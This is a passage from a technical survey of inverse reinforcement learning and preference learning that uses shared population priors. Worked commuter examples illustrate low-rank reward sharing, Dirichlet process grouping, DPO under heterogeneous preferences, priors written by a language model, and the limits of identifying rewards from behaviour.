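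The learner estimates the loadings and components together by maximizing the likelihood of the recorded actions, with a penalty on the squares of both. This is equivalent to finding the peak of a posterior with normal priors centred on zero. The components contain the shared information and replace the population distribution.

For example, suppose a city has three junctions, each with a fast and a scenic option, and there are two components, "hurry" and "view". The table shows the log-odds of the fast option.

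| Junction | Hurry component | View component | A commuter with loadings 1 and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| Bridge | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Station | −1 | 2 | 1 |

If the commuter's records cover only home and the bridge, the learner can solve 2w₁ − w₂ = 1 and w₁ + w₂ = 2 to find that both loadings are 1. It then predicts log-odds of 1 at the station, or a 73% chance that the commuter takes the fast option, even though this commuter has never been there. It can do this because it learns the components at the station from other people's trips and the loadings from the commuter's own trips elsewhere.

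### Who has to visit each place

This works only if the loadings of the station's visitors vary enough. Suppose every visitor had loadings of 1 and 1. Their choices would show that the two components add up to 1 at the station, but not the value of each. The values could be −1 and 2, or 3 and −2. For someone with loadings of 2 and 0, the first pair implies a 12% chance of choosing the fast option and the second a 99.8% chance. Adding more visitors of the same kind would never show what each value is, but adding a few who differ in how much they care about the view would.

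Tran and colleagues express this condition as a coverage constant, which has to be above zero:

c₀ = min over Δ of  Σ_{i,s} d_is · ‖Δ_is‖² / ‖Δ‖²

Here Δ is a possible error in the table of scores, restricted roughly to errors that the low-rank assumption does not rule out. The fraction of the data that comes from person i in state s is d_is. The numerator counts errors only where there are data, so if a possible error affects only entries with no data, c₀ is zero and more data of the same kind won't reveal the error. For c₀ to be positive, the people who visit each state must at least vary, as a group, along all k components.

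When the condition holds, the error in the fitted scores shrinks with the square root of the number of recorded actions. The error grows with √k and 1/c₀, so poor coverage can cancel the benefit of a large dataset. The theorem applies to finite environments with known dynamics.

Tran and colleagues also tested the condition experimentally. In selected states, they deleted observations from the people who contributed most to one direction of variation, and in comparable states they deleted the same number without targeting that direction. The error grew mainly in the targeted direction, as the theory predicts, so the cause was losing those particular people's observations and not just having less data.

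### Recovering rewards with k calculations

The method learns policies first and rewards afterwards, like the policy optimality prior of Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf, but it calculates the rewards directly from the policies. In the maximum entropy model,

R(s,a) = log π(a | s) + V(s) − γ · E[V(s′)]

Any choice of V gives a reward that fits the policy, so the analyst needs a convention to pick one. In the experiments, each person's rewards had to average zero across the actions in each state. V can then be computed from log π by solving a set of linear equations, which is the step that takes the most computation.

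Because the equations are linear, the learner can solve them once for each component and combine the results. If the hurry component corresponds to reward r₁ and the view component to r₂, the commuter with loadings of 1 and 1 has reward r₁ + r₂. With four components, this takes four calculations however many people there are, and each new person adds only k loadings. Separate fitting takes one calculation for each person.

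The exact calculation can still require one solution per person. The logarithm of a policy equals the scores minus a term that makes the probabilities in each state add up to 1, and this term is not a mix of the k components. Tran and colleagues leave the term out. This generally causes an error, which disappears if actions do not affect which state comes next.

In a direct comparison, the exact version recovered rewards better in five of 12 tests, the shortcut did better in another five, and the remaining two showed no clear difference. These tests involved only five to eight people. The guarantee covers the slower, exact version, so the evidence for the faster shortcut is experimental.

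### How well low-rank sharing works

Tran and colleagues used three simulated environments. In FourRooms, agents collect coloured objects in a grid. In Highway, they drive among other cars. In RecSim, users choose recommended items and grow tired of topics they see too often. The next table gives results for 128 agents with 500 recorded decisions each. The correlations are between inferred and true rewards in states that an agent never visited but other agents did. Separate fitting uses GenPQR, a single-agent method that recovers rewards from policies in the same way, and the clustering method is a version of EM with four groups.

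| Environment | Low-rank | Separate fitting | Clustering | Speed relative to separate fitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 0.88 | 0.74 | 0.88 | about 13 times |
| FourRooms | 0.53 | 0.39 | 0.24 | about 6 times |
| RecSim | 0.78 | 0.18 | 0.35 | about 4 times |

The low-rank method's running time grew roughly as N^0.21, where N is the number of agents. Going from eight agents to 128 therefore multiplied the time by about 1.8, compared with roughly 16 for fitting each agent separately. Accuracy hardly changed as the number of agents grew.

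Sharing helped most when records were short. With 100 decisions per agent on Highway, the low-rank method still had a correlation of 0.84, while separate fitting fell to −0.10. Clustering did almost as well there, at 0.82, so the advantage of continuous mixes over groups depends on the environment.

The inferred rewards were also useful after the environment changed. In RecSim, Tran and colleagues made each user's favourite topic appear less often, then used the inferred rewards to plan for the new conditions. Results from low-rank rewards stayed about the same as users spent more time in states missing from their own records. Results from two methods that fitted each user separately fell by around 17 percentage points for each additional tenth of their time that users spent in such states.

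All the agents were simulated, and their true rewards were weighted sums of four hidden features. Four components was therefore a reasonable choice from the start, though not exactly right, because the relation between rewards and policies is not linear. Performance declined gradually when k was too small and levelled off when it was too large, so a wrong k need not ruin performance. Tran and colleagues say that tests on real behaviour are still needed.

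They do not report how the method treats minorities. If ten people in 1,000 share a preference that no mix of common components can express, they need a component of their own. The penalty weakens every component, and one that only ten people use contributes little to the fit, so the learner may drop it. The effect would be the same as when a Dirichlet process absorbs a small group, but there would be no group label to show what happened.

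The lack of a posterior also hides how much a prediction depends on the prior. Suppose the commuter's many recorded trips all start at home, so the data establish only that 2w₁ − w₂ = 1. A weak penalty then selects the smallest loadings that fit, 0.4 and −0.2, and the predicted chance of the fast option at the station is 31%. With standard normal priors on the loadings and the same components, a posterior would give that chance a 95% interval from about 3% to 86%. An assistant given only the 31% has no reason to ask the commuter before choosing.

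### When goals change along the way

The methods so far assume that a person's reward stays the same throughout a demonstration. Michini and How's *Bayesian Nonparametric Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2012) dropped this assumption by applying the Chinese restaurant process to individual observations. Each recorded action belongs to a group, and each group has a subgoal, which is a state the person is trying to reach at that moment.

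Subgoals also reduce the amount of planning. If the only candidates are states that appear in the demonstrations, the learner can solve one planning problem for each state before sampling and reuse the solutions. The method still keeps a posterior, but over a much simpler set of rewards, so it could not easily represent a commuter who weighs speed against scenery throughout the trip.

The Chinese restaurant process also ignores order, so it cannot represent the fact that a goal usually lasts for a while. Suppose a commuter makes one trip a day for a week, with three motorway trips, one river trip and three more motorway trips, and the commuter's reward each day is X or Y. If both rewards are equally common and the days are independent, the probability that the commuter had reward Y on the day of the river trip is 0.85. If each day's reward has a 95% chance of carrying over to the next day,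 that probability falls to 0.04, and the river trip looks like a mistake.

Zhu and colleagues model this persistence by treating the goal as a Markov chain, in which the next goal depends on the current one. They fit the model using EM, which gives a probability for each goal at each moment but only one estimate of each reward.

Persistence makes the inferred goals steadier, but it also makes the learner slower to detect real changes. In the commuter example, two river trips in a row would raise the probability of reward Y on those days only to 0.20. With three in a row, it would reach 0.59 on the middle day. If the commuter wants the river road for only a single day, the learner will treat that trip as a wrong turn.

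## How do shared priors work when people compare options instead of demonstrating?

When people answer questions such as "Which of these two roads do you prefer?", the hierarchical model changes only in the formula that links a reward to the data. Each person is a task, their answers are the data, and their reward still comes from an unknown population. With comparisons, the analyst also has to know which answers came from the same person, because they usually can't tell a divided population from an indifferent one if the answers are anonymous.

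### From trips to answers

Most work on comparisons uses the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. If R_i(A) and R_i(B) are person i's rewards for two options, the probability that this person chooses A is

P(A over B | R_i) = exp(R_i(A)) / [exp(R_i(A)) + exp(R_i(B))] = σ(R_i(A) − R_i(B))

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)). This is the softmax policy with two actions and c = 1. A commuter with reward X therefore names the motorway with probability 0.858, the same as the probability of taking it.

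The levels above this formula stay as they were:

P(population | all answers) ∝ P(population) × Π_i Σ_R P(R | population) · Π_q P(answer q of person i | R)

In the earlier example with populations A and B, three commuters who each say "motorway" once raise the probability of population A to 0.956, just as three single motorway trips did.

Comparisons take less computation than demonstrations. If a question describes both trips completely, the analyst only has to add up the rewards along each one, without solving a decision process. The analyst also picks the questions and can ask about a road the commuter has never taken. But answering a question doesn't commit people to act, and they may not do what they say they would.

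### A common prior for hearing-aid users

Fitting a hearing aid involves playing someone pairs of sounds and asking which is better. This is slow and tiring for the listener, so there is good reason to use other listeners' answers as well. Birlutiu, Groot and Heskes describe a method for doing this in *Multi-Task Preference Learning with Gaussian Processes* and give a fuller account in *Multi-Task Preference Learning with an Application to Hearing-Aid Personalization* (2009).

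A utility function U describes a listener's preferences, plays the role of the reward, and has a Gaussian process prior. Under this prior, the utilities of any finite set of sounds have a joint normal distribution, and a function called a kernel sets how strongly they vary together. With the Gaussian kernel in the study, the kernel value is 0.61 for two sounds whose features are a distance of 1 apart and 0.01 for two sounds at a distance of 3. An answer about one sound therefore helps estimate the utilities of similar sounds but helps little with very different ones.

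To share information between people, Birlutiu and colleagues write listener j's utility as a weighted sum of kernels, one for each sound in the experiment:

U_j(x) = Σ_i α_ji · κ(x, x_i)

The weights α_j describe listener j, and all listeners' weights come from one normal distribution with mean μ and covariance C. This gives the same model as a Gaussian process placed directly on the utilities for the sounds in the experiment, but the two models can differ for a new sound.

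An EM algorithm learns μ and C from M listeners:

1. **E step.** Combine the current μ and C with each listener's answers. Approximate the resulting posterior for α_j by a normal distribution with mean a_j and covariance S_j.
2. **M step.** Set μ to the average of the a_j. Then set C = [I + Σ_j S_j + Σ_j (a_j − μ)(a_j − μ)ᵀ] / (M + 1), where I is the identity matrix and comes from the hyperprior.

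Suppose four listeners have one weight each, with posterior means of 1, 2, 2 and 3 and posterior variances of 0.5. The new μ is 2 and the new variance is (1 + 2 + 2)/5 = 1. The middle term is the sum of the listeners' posterior variances. Without it, the new variance would be too small, because the prior pulls the posterior means closer together than the true weights. Fitting the penalty strength λ and the individual weights together in Gleave and Habryka's objective had the same problem.

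The method still produces a single best-fitting prior, as in empirical Bayes. Inference for a new listener starts from μ and C as if they were known exactly.

The study used data from 14 people with normal hearing and 18 with impaired hearing, each of whom had compared 576 pairs of sounds. Birlutiu and colleagues left out one listener at a time and learned the prior from the others in the same group. They then trained on a growing number of the left-out listener's answers and predicted answers they had set aside. They compared this with using a flat prior, which contains no information about other people. Predictions were significantly better with the learned prior when training used few answers, and the difference shrank as more were added.

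The published charts show how often the two models disagreed and how often the learned prior was right when they did. The number of questions the prior saved isn't reported. If the models disagree on 10% of comparisons and the learned prior is right in 70% of those, its overall accuracy is 4 percentage points higher than the other model's. The charts' scales end at 15% and 80%, which would correspond to a gain of 9 points, so the real gain was probably smaller.

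It is also unclear how much of the gain depended on modeling listeners as having different preferences. The study did not test a single utility function fitted to everyone else's answers, which would also have given a new listener a head start.

Houlsby, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues, in *Collaborative Gaussian Processes for Preference Learning*, combine Gaussian processes with a search for a few dimensions that describe many users, much as Tran and colleagues later described people as mixes of common components. They simplify the calculation with a "preference kernel". A comparison depends only on the difference U(x) − U(x′), which is itself a Gaussian process over pairs of options. The covariance between two such differences follows directly from the original kernel:

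κ(x, y) + κ(x′, y′) − κ(x, y′) − κ(x′, y)

The analyst can then treat each comparison as a yes-or-no observation of one function, and can also include known characteristics of the users.

### Sorting 53,757 college applicants

Birlutiu and colleagues divided their listeners into two groups by hand and suggested that an algorithm might find the groups instead. A Dirichlet process prior can find groups from comparisons, as it did from demonstrations. Caron, Teh and Murphy (2014), in *Bayesian nonparametric Plackett-Luce models for the analysis of preferences*, used one to model the choices of all 53,757 people who applied for Irish degree programmes through the central applications office in 2000. Each applicant could rank up to ten of the 533 programmes.

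The Plackett–Luce model extends Bradley–Terry from pairs to rankings. Every programme k has a positive rating w_k, which corresponds to exp(R). The applicant picks a first choice with probability proportional to its rating, then picks a second from the programmes that are left, and so on:

P(ranking) = Π_i w_(i) / (sum of the ratings of all programmes not yet picked)

Here w_(i) is the rating of the programme in position i. For example, an applicant with ratings of 6 for medicine, 3 for law and 1 for arts ranks medicine first and law second with probability 6/10 × 3/4 = 0.45.

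Caron and colleagues put a Dirichlet process over applicants, so that each group of applicants shares one set of ratings. The ratings come from a gamma process, which allows for infinitely many programmes and reserves some of the total rating for those that nobody has ranked yet. This is useful because new programmes often join the list after its first publication. If we rescale a gamma process so that its ratings add up to 1, it becomes a Dirichlet process. The model therefore uses Dirichlet processes in both of the ways compared earlier, with one dividing applicants among groups and another, within each group, dividing the total rating among programmes.

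Combining the two creates a problem if each group draws its own programmes from a continuous base distribution, because no programme could then belong to two groups. Two applicants who both listed medicine at University College Dublin would have to be in the same group, and so would anyone who shared a programme with either of them. These overlaps would put nearly everyone in one group. Caron and colleagues avoid this by linking the groups' ratings so that the same programme can appear in every group with a different rating in each. The hierarchical Dirichlet process described earlier solves the same problem for rewards.

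The groups found in the data differed mainly in subject and college location. This is relevant to an Irish debate about whether students choose coherently or follow prestige. One applicant ranked primary teaching first, followed by law, European studies, French and arts. The subjects have little in common, but all the colleges are within 100 km of each other.

Gormley and Murphy's earlier analysis of applicants (2006) used a fixed number of groups and a criterion that penalizes each additional one. According to Caron and colleagues, this kept it from finding small groups. Their own model can find them, although a count of small groups from a Dirichlet process needs the checks described earlier. *A Dirichlet Process Mixture Model of Discrete Choice* (2018) also uses a Dirichlet process prior, but for single choices instead of rankings.

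### Why the analyst has to link answers to people

When someone ranks ten programmes, we know that one person made all the choices in the ranking. If we don't know which choices came from the same person, important differences between people can disappear from the data.

Suppose half of a population chooses A over B with probability 0.9, and the other half does so with probability 0.1. If each person answers once, A gets 50% of the answers on average, the same as if everyone were indifferent. Adding more people does not help distinguish the two cases, as with the commuters who each recorded only one trip.

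Asking each person twice helps distinguish a divided population from an indifferent one. Someone from the divided population gives the same answer both times with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, compared with 0.50 for someone who is indifferent. If 16 of 20 people repeat their answer, the odds in favor of the divided population increase by a factor of about 46. The analyst needs to know which answers came from the same person, but not who that person is. However, people may repeat an answer because they remember it, so asking two related questions may be better than asking the same question twice.

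Two answers per person are not enough to determine how preferences vary across a population. Suppose 32% of people always choose A, 32% always choose B and the rest are indifferent. Pairs of answers from this population also agree 82% of the time, and even three answers per person cannot distinguish it from the population with two halves. The two populations differ once each person gives four answers, when all four match for 66% of people in the population with two halves and 69% in this one.

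Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, show that the problem affects the choice of policy as well as the description of preferences. They assume a single policy has to serve everyone and should maximize the average reward across types of user. They prove that, with at least two options and two types, anonymous comparisons are not enough to determine even how the options rank by average reward.

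Suppose, for example, that 20% of people choose A over B with probability 0.98 and the other 80% choose it with probability 0.38. Overall, A gets 50% of the answers. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the first group's reward for A is 3.89 higher than for B, and the second group's is 0.49 lower, so the average reward is 0.39 higher for A. If we swap the labels A and B, the average is 0.39 higher for B, but A still gets 50% of the answers. The same data therefore fit two populations for which the right decisions are opposite.

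An extra assumption, such as that everyone values a discount equally, can sometimes replace the links. Suppose the analyst offers the population with two halves a discount on A that raises everyone's reward for it by 2.2. People who liked A now choose it 99% of the time and the others 50% of the time, so A's share is 74%. In an indifferent population it would be 90%, so one answer per person is enough to tell the two populations apart. *Bayesian nonparametric estimation and consistency of mixed multinomial logit choice models* (2011) covers data in which each person makes one choice, and puts a Dirichlet process prior on the distribution of preferences in the population.

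### What one reward model learns from a divided population

Developers of language models collect comparisons between pairs of responses and usually fit one reward function to all of them. They then train the model to produce responses with a high reward. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a widely used alternative, trains the model directly on the comparisons without fitting a separate reward function, but it also assumes that everyone has the same reward function.

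With enough data from a divided population, DPO ranks responses by their Borda count, the probability that a random person prefers a response to a randomly chosen alternative. Shirali and colleagues give an example with three types of user and summaries of three lengths. The first type gives long summaries a reward of 4, medium ones 1 and short ones 0. The second gives short summaries 4, medium ones 1 and long ones 0. The third gives medium summaries 1 and the others 0. Short and long summaries have an average reward of 1.33 and medium ones 1, but DPO would favour medium summaries, which no type likes strongly, because they have the highest Borda count. Their lead is tiny, as they win only 50.3% of comparisons with either alternative.

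The Borda count also depends on which alternatives the developer includes. Shirali and colleagues estimated rewards for the answer options in 1,519 survey questions from the Pew Research Center. Changing how often each option appeared in comparisons could reorder the options in 306 of the questions and change the top option in 136.

Their first remedy uses linked pairs of answers. Let Δ be the average difference in reward between two responses. A single reward function predicts that people choose the first with probability σ(Δ). When people differ, a better approximation is

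σ(Δ) + ½ · σ″(Δ) · V

where V is the variance of the reward difference across people and σ″ is the second derivative of σ. In the 20–80 example above, σ(Δ) is 0.60 although the true share is 0.50. With the true V of 3.07, the correction brings the prediction down to 0.52.

Anonymous data are not enough to estimate V. Shirali and colleagues prove that no estimator in a broad class, which covers most practical learning methods, converges to V from such data. Linked pairs show how much people's choice probabilities vary, and dividing that variance by σ′(Δ)² gives an estimate of V. But this estimate is accurate only if people differ little. In the example it is 0.99, less than a third of the true value, and the prediction stays at 0.57. This underestimate may be one reason why exaggerating the correction worked better in their simulations than the normal strength their theory suggests.

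Their second remedy is to ask one person of each type about every pair of responses and use only the unanimous answers. Suppose two types prefer the first response with probability 0.9 and a third with probability 0.1. All three choose the first with probability 0.081 and the second with probability 0.009, so the odds that a unanimous answer favors the first are 9 to 1. The logarithm of 9 is the sum of the three types' reward differences, so the average reward can be recovered from unanimous answers.

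To test this with a language model, they relabelled a public set of chatbot conversations using three simulated types of user, who preferred long, short and medium-length texts respectively. They then fine-tuned Llama-3-8B. A reward model trained on anonymous answers matched the true average reward on 89.6% of test pairs, while one trained on unanimous answers matched it on 93.9%. For DPO, the figures were 67.4% and 71.7%.

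Getting this 4.3-point gain with real people would take many more answers. In the simulation, the researchers drew new answers from all three types until the answers agreed. With the probabilities in the example, this takes 11 rounds on average, or 33 answers for one usable label. Shirali and colleagues also prove that, with more than three types, any loss function that trains the policy directly and converges to the right policy has to discard every set of answers in which the types disagree. They suggest that it is more practical to learn a reward model for each type and average the models. A shared prior would be useful there, because each type or person may have given only a few answers.

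### A hidden variable for each user

Some methods keep the differences between users instead of averaging them out. EM-DPO combines DPO with expectation-maximization to learn a policy for each type of user and how common each type is. Shirali and colleagues object that this adds a lot of complexity without a guarantee, and that identifying the types requires further assumptions.

Variational preference learning, which Poddar and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses a continuous hidden variable instead of a fixed list of types. Like Yu and colleagues' method for demonstrations, it uses one network to infer the variable and another to compute the rewards. The first network needs several previous comparisons from the same user, so this approach also depends on knowing which answers came from the same person.

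The population with two halves shows how much an ideal version could gain. A single reward model can predict a person's next answer with probability only 0.50. After one answer, the person belongs to the half that favors that answer with probability 0.9, and the next answer matches the first with probability 0.82. After two matching answers, the probability that the next one also matches rises to 0.89. More answers can't raise it above 0.90, because people still make random choices.

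Real preferences are harder to place on one scale than this. An average user can also be a poor starting point, as Puech and colleagues found with simulated students whose profiles differed widely.

### Priors fitted to people and priors written by a language model

A population prior requires data from a population, which a new product does not have. *Agentic-Priors* (Arcanjo, Li and Stein, 2026) tested whether a language model could supply the prior instead. The researchers gave Qwen3-32B a description of the choice and the person, and asked it how much that person would pay for each feature, such as an hour less travel time.

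The answers become the mean of a normal prior on the weights in a choice model. For example, if the answer is 30 Swiss francs per hour of travel and one franc of cost has a weight of −1, one minute of travel has a weight of −30/60 = −0.5. After putting all the weights on a common scale, Arcanjo and colleagues give each one a standard deviation of 1. They also asked the language model for plausible ranges, but had to widen these about 16-fold before the choice model learned from choices as quickly as it did with a standard deviation of 1.

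The comparison covers seven public datasets on travel, cars, beer and credit cards, with 100 test users in each. The population prior is a hierarchical model fitted to the choices of all the other people in a dataset, who number from under 300 to about 1,200. The table gives the percentage of choices each prior predicted correctly before it was given any of the test user's choices. Both informed priors also used facts about the test user, such as age and income.

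| Choices | No information | Written by a language model | Fitted to other people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss intercity travel | 25.8 | 62.5 | 70.3 |
| London trips | 21.6 | 61.9 | 78.3 |
| Cars, United States | 33.6 | 52.3 | 64.1 |
| Cars, China | 36.3 | 43.6 | 50.1 |
| Electric or petrol car | 48.5 | 53.5 | 66.0 |
| Beer | 35.1 | 48.2 | 54.0 |
| Credit cards | 51.0 | 62.7 | 74.5 |

The fitted prior was 6 to 16 points more accurate than the language model's prior, a significant difference on every dataset except beer. The language model's prior beat the uninformed prior by 5 to 40 points on every dataset. The largest of those gains are somewhat inflated, because the uninformed prior did worse than random guessing on both travel datasets.

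A person's own choices quickly make the language model's prior less useful. On London trips, electric cars and beer, the uninformed prior caught up in accuracy after a single observed choice. On Swiss travel, American cars and credit cards, the language model's prior still led by 2 to 4 points at the last step that all users reached. The fitted prior's lead over the language model's prior also shrank as choices accumulated, but it stayed ahead.

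The two priors differ in their covariances as well as their means. The fitted prior includes how much people vary and which preferences go together, while the language model's prior treats every weight as independent. If two weights have the same spread and a correlation of 0.8, learning that someone's first weight is 1 above average raises the estimate of the second by 0.8, whereas an independent prior would leave that estimate unchanged. When Arcanjo and colleagues combined the language model's means with the fitted covariance, learning became faster on six of the seven datasets. On four of them, the combination finished within about one point of the fitted prior. Changing the covariance made little difference before the first choice, so the initial gap comes from errors in the language model's estimates of what people want on average.

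Facts about the person improved the language model's accuracy only on Swiss travel, London trips and beer, by 7 to 15 points. They made no significant difference on the three car datasets and lowered accuracy by 3 points on credit cards. So on most of the datasets, the model's predictions were mainly guesses about the whole population's preferences.

Arcanjo and colleagues also measured how many people one would have to survey to fit a prior that performs as well as the language model's. It took between about 6 and 40 people by log-loss, which penalizes confident mistakes heavily, and at most about 6 by accuracy, except for beer, which took about 65. These numbers may slightly overstate how good the language model's prior is. The fitted priors used a single estimate of the population's mean and covariance and ignored how uncertain that estimate is with few people, and some of the smallest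 surveys produced badly overconfident priors. A full hierarchical model would account for this uncertainty and might need fewer people.

Another option is to skip the explicit prior and show the language model a person's earlier choices directly. Given the same information, this was never significantly more accurate than updating the language model's prior by Bayes' rule, and it was up to 18 points less accurate. On four datasets, it fell further behind as the number of choices grew.

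All of these choices come from public datasets, so Qwen3-32B may have been trained on published analyses of some of them. Its guesses could be worse for a new product, for which a developer has no survey to use instead.

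## Does seeing more tasks settle what people want?

Observing more tasks teaches a learner more about how people behave, but it often doesn't settle what they want, because different rewards can produce exactly the same behaviour. Skalse and Abate (2024) describe two problems in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. First, several rewards can fit one policy even if the analyst knows how people turn rewards into actions. Watching people in different environments can often solve this problem. Second, no simple model captures how people turn rewards into actions in practice, so the analyst needs assumptions that behaviour alone cannot confirm.

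### Two rewards with one policy

The commuter in a hurry had reward X, which is 5 for the clear motorway, 2 for the river road and 0 for everything else, including a traffic jam. Reward Z is 4 for the clear motorway, 4 for a jam and 2 for the river road, so a commuter with reward Z likes the motorway and doesn't mind sitting in traffic. At home, the motorway is worth 0.9 × (0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 4) = 3.6 under Z, the same as under X, and the river road is worth 1.8 under both. With c = 1, both commuters take the motorway with probability 0.858, so we can't tell them apart however many trips we observe.

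This is an example of potential-based shaping. Choose any number Φ(s), called a potential, for each state, and change the reward to

R′(s,a) = R(s,a) + γ · E[Φ(s′)] − Φ(s)

where s′ is the next state. The amount added for reaching a state is subtracted again in that state, so only the starting potential is left over and Q′(s,a) = Q(s,a) − Φ(s). Every action in a state loses the same amount, which leaves the softmax policy unchanged. X becomes Z with a potential of 1 for the clear motorway, −4 for the jam and 0 elsewhere. At home the added terms cancel, because 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 4 = 0.

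In the maximum entropy model, as with the low-rank method, an analyst can choose any value function V and find a reward that fits the policy. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove that these are the only rewards that fit if the temperature is known, so one number per state remains free. With 100 states and four actions, a reward function has 400 values, and the policy leaves 100 degrees of freedom among them. The softmax policy based on Q* leaves the same number free if c is known.

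The choice between X and Z matters once the environment changes. Suppose roadworks raise the probability of a jam from 0.2 to 0.6. Under X, the motorway is now worth 1.8, the same as the river road, and the commuter takes each half the time. Under Z, the commuter still takes the motorway 86% of the time.

### More people on the same roads

If every commuter faces the same roads, each record is equally likely under X and Z, so Bayes' rule leaves the ratio of their probabilities unchanged:

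P(X | d) / P(Z | d) = P(X) / P(Z)

Learning how common each candidate is in the population does not help tell X from Z, because the data depend only on the combined share of people with X or Z. Suppose X, Y and Z are the only candidates and every split of the population among them is equally likely beforehand. After 100 commuters whose records clearly rule out Y, the next commuter has X or Z with probability 0.99, but each has a probability of 0.495. If the analyst had initially considered X nine times as probable as Z, X would still be nine times as probable after the 100 records.

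A continuous population prior can hide this problem. If the model uses one between-task variance for all reward weights, commuters who agree about roads make that variance smaller. The model then infers that they also agree about jams, although their records contain no evidence either way.

The low-rank method of Tran and colleagues removes the ambiguity by assumption. For every person i and state s, the true reward has to satisfy

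Σ_a μ(a | s) · r_i(s,a) = g(s)

where the analyst chooses μ and g in advance and uses the same ones for everybody. With the zero average from their experiments, the commuter's roads themselves get a reward of 0, because there is nothing to choose there, and the two options at home get 0.9 and −0.9. This fits the original behaviour perfectly. But it implies that roadworks make no difference, which is wrong for someone with reward X. The method's guarantees for new environments therefore apply only to people whose real rewards obey the rule, and their behaviour in the old environment can't show whether they do.

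### One person on different roads

Now suppose the analyst sees the same commuter before and during the roadworks, and the share of motorway trips falls from 86% to 50%. Let C, J and V be the rewards for the clear motorway, the jam and the river road. With c = 1, the two shares imply

0.8C + 0.2J − V = 2

0.4C + 0.6J − V = 0

Subtracting one equation from the other gives C − J = 5, and then C − V = 3. X satisfies both and Z does not. Only a constant added to all three rewards remains unknown.

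Cao and colleagues give a general condition for two people who have the same reward but face different transition probabilities, T₁ and T₂, or different discount factors, γ₁ and γ₂. Their pair of decision problems is "value-distinguishing" if the equation

w₁(s) − γ₁ · Σ T₁(s′ | s,a) · w₁(s′) = w₂(s) − γ₂ · Σ T₂(s′ | s,a) · w₂(s′), for all s and a,

holds only when w₁ or w₂ is constant. The left side is a change in the reward that has no effect on behaviour in the first problem, and the right side is the same for the second. If the condition holds, no change other than a constant can go unnoticed in both, so the two policies determine the reward up to a constant.

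This is hard to check directly, but Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) turn it into a calculation in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They place the matrices I − γ₁T₁ₐ and I − γ₂T₂ₐ side by side for each action a, then stack the results for all actions. The reward is identifiable up to a constant exactly when this matrix has rank 2|S| − 1, where |S| is the number of states. In a grid with 100 states, either two levels of random movement or a change in the discount factor alone was enough to identify the reward up to a constant.

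A different discount factor would not help for the commuter. The rewards of both roads arrive one step after the choice, so changing γ only rescales the difference between them. In general, changing γ alone removes the ambiguity if the differences between the actions' transition matrices, stacked together, have rank |S| − 1. The commuter has a choice only at home, so the rank is 1, and 4 is needed. The same condition determines whether one person's policy is enough to identify a reward that depends only on the state. Requiring state-only rewards, as the Dirichlet prior on reward shares does, therefore sometimes removes the ambiguity, but it does not here because X and Z are both state-only.

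Some parts of a reward can't be identified from any number of environments. Rolland and colleagues prove that full identification is impossible if part of the state, such as the weather, changes independently of everything else, including what the person does. A commuter who enjoys rainy days can't make it rain, so this preference never affects a choice. In a model of company investment with 400 states, where productivity changes in this way, the matrix had rank 552 instead of the required 799. The reward became identifiable when the researchers assumed it was a weighted sum of three known features. A short, correct list of features can help Choi and Kim's method in the same way.

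### Different people on different roads

These theorems require the analyst to know that the people observed share a reward. In a Dirichlet process mixture, the analyst has to infer this. Suppose one commuter faces no roadworks and takes the motorway on 86% of days, while another faces roadworks and takes it on 50%. Both may have reward X, or the first may have reward Z and the second may not care which road they take. The data fit both explanations equally well, so the answer depends on the prior probability that two people share a reward.

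A continuous population model can do better if there are many commuters in each place. If both groups come from the same population, the difference between their average choices shows how much people dislike jams on average, which fitting each commuter separately can't show. But the groups may not come from the same population, because people who hate jams may avoid living near a road that often has them.

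### Wanting something or choosing badly

So far, the analyst has known how people turn rewards into choices. If the analyst doesn't know this, different rewards can explain the same choices. In a one-step choice, the softmax policy depends only on the products c · R(a), so reversing the signs of both R and c leaves the policy unchanged. A commuter with reward X and c = 1 takes the motorway with probability 0.858, and so does a commuter with reward −X and c = −1, who would rather avoid the clear motorway but tends to choose the worse option. Observing choices between other roads would not separate the two explanations, because they make the same predictions everywhere. Requiring rewards to be non-negative would not help either, since adding 5 to every state's reward makes −X non-negative without affecting any choice.

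Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, generalise this argument. They define a planner as the rule that turns a reward into a policy. Any reward can explain any behaviour if the planner is chosen to suit it. For example, the same behaviour could come from a person who wants nothing and simply acts that way, or from a person who wants exactly what they do at each moment.

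Preferring simple explanations probably doesn't exclude the two just mentioned. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. These two explanations need little more than a description of the behaviour itself. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that a realistic account is longer, because it must also describe when people make mistakes and how large those mistakes are. Their point about reversed signs doesn't depend on this conjecture. Putting a minus sign in front of both the planner and the reward barely changes the length of the program, so we can't use simplicity to determine whether someone is pursuing a goal or its opposite.

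They conclude that an analyst needs "normative assumptions" about what counts as roughly rational behaviour or which goals are plausible. A joint prior over rewards and policies makes these assumptions explicit. The distribution of policies for a given reward serves as the planner, and the Gamma prior that Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf place on c excludes negative values. The policy-optimality prior similarly makes large shortfalls improbable.

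Suppose an analyst assigns a 1% probability to a negative c and considers X and −X equally likely. After years of mostly motorway trips by one commuter, −X still has a probability of 1%. Other commuters' records can reduce that probability if mistakes are independent, because 100 people are unlikely to all choose backwards. If the whole population might share the error, the probability of −X stays at 1% however many commuters there are.

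### Errors that everyone makes

People can also all share less extreme errors. Suppose the motorway jams on 20% of days, but alarming radio reports have convinced all commuters that the figure is 70%. Those with reward X then value the motorway at 0.9 × 0.3 × 5 = 1.35 and take it on only 39% of days. An analyst who knows the motorway rewards but assumes that commuters know the true risk will infer a reward of 4.5 for the river road instead of 2. An assistant using this result would choose the river road and lose 1.8 in value on each trip.

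A population model makes this worse. Since all the commuters seem to love the river, the model shifts its estimates of new commuters' preferences strongly towards the same conclusion. If some people overestimated the risk and others underestimated it, their errors would at least partly cancel in the population mean.

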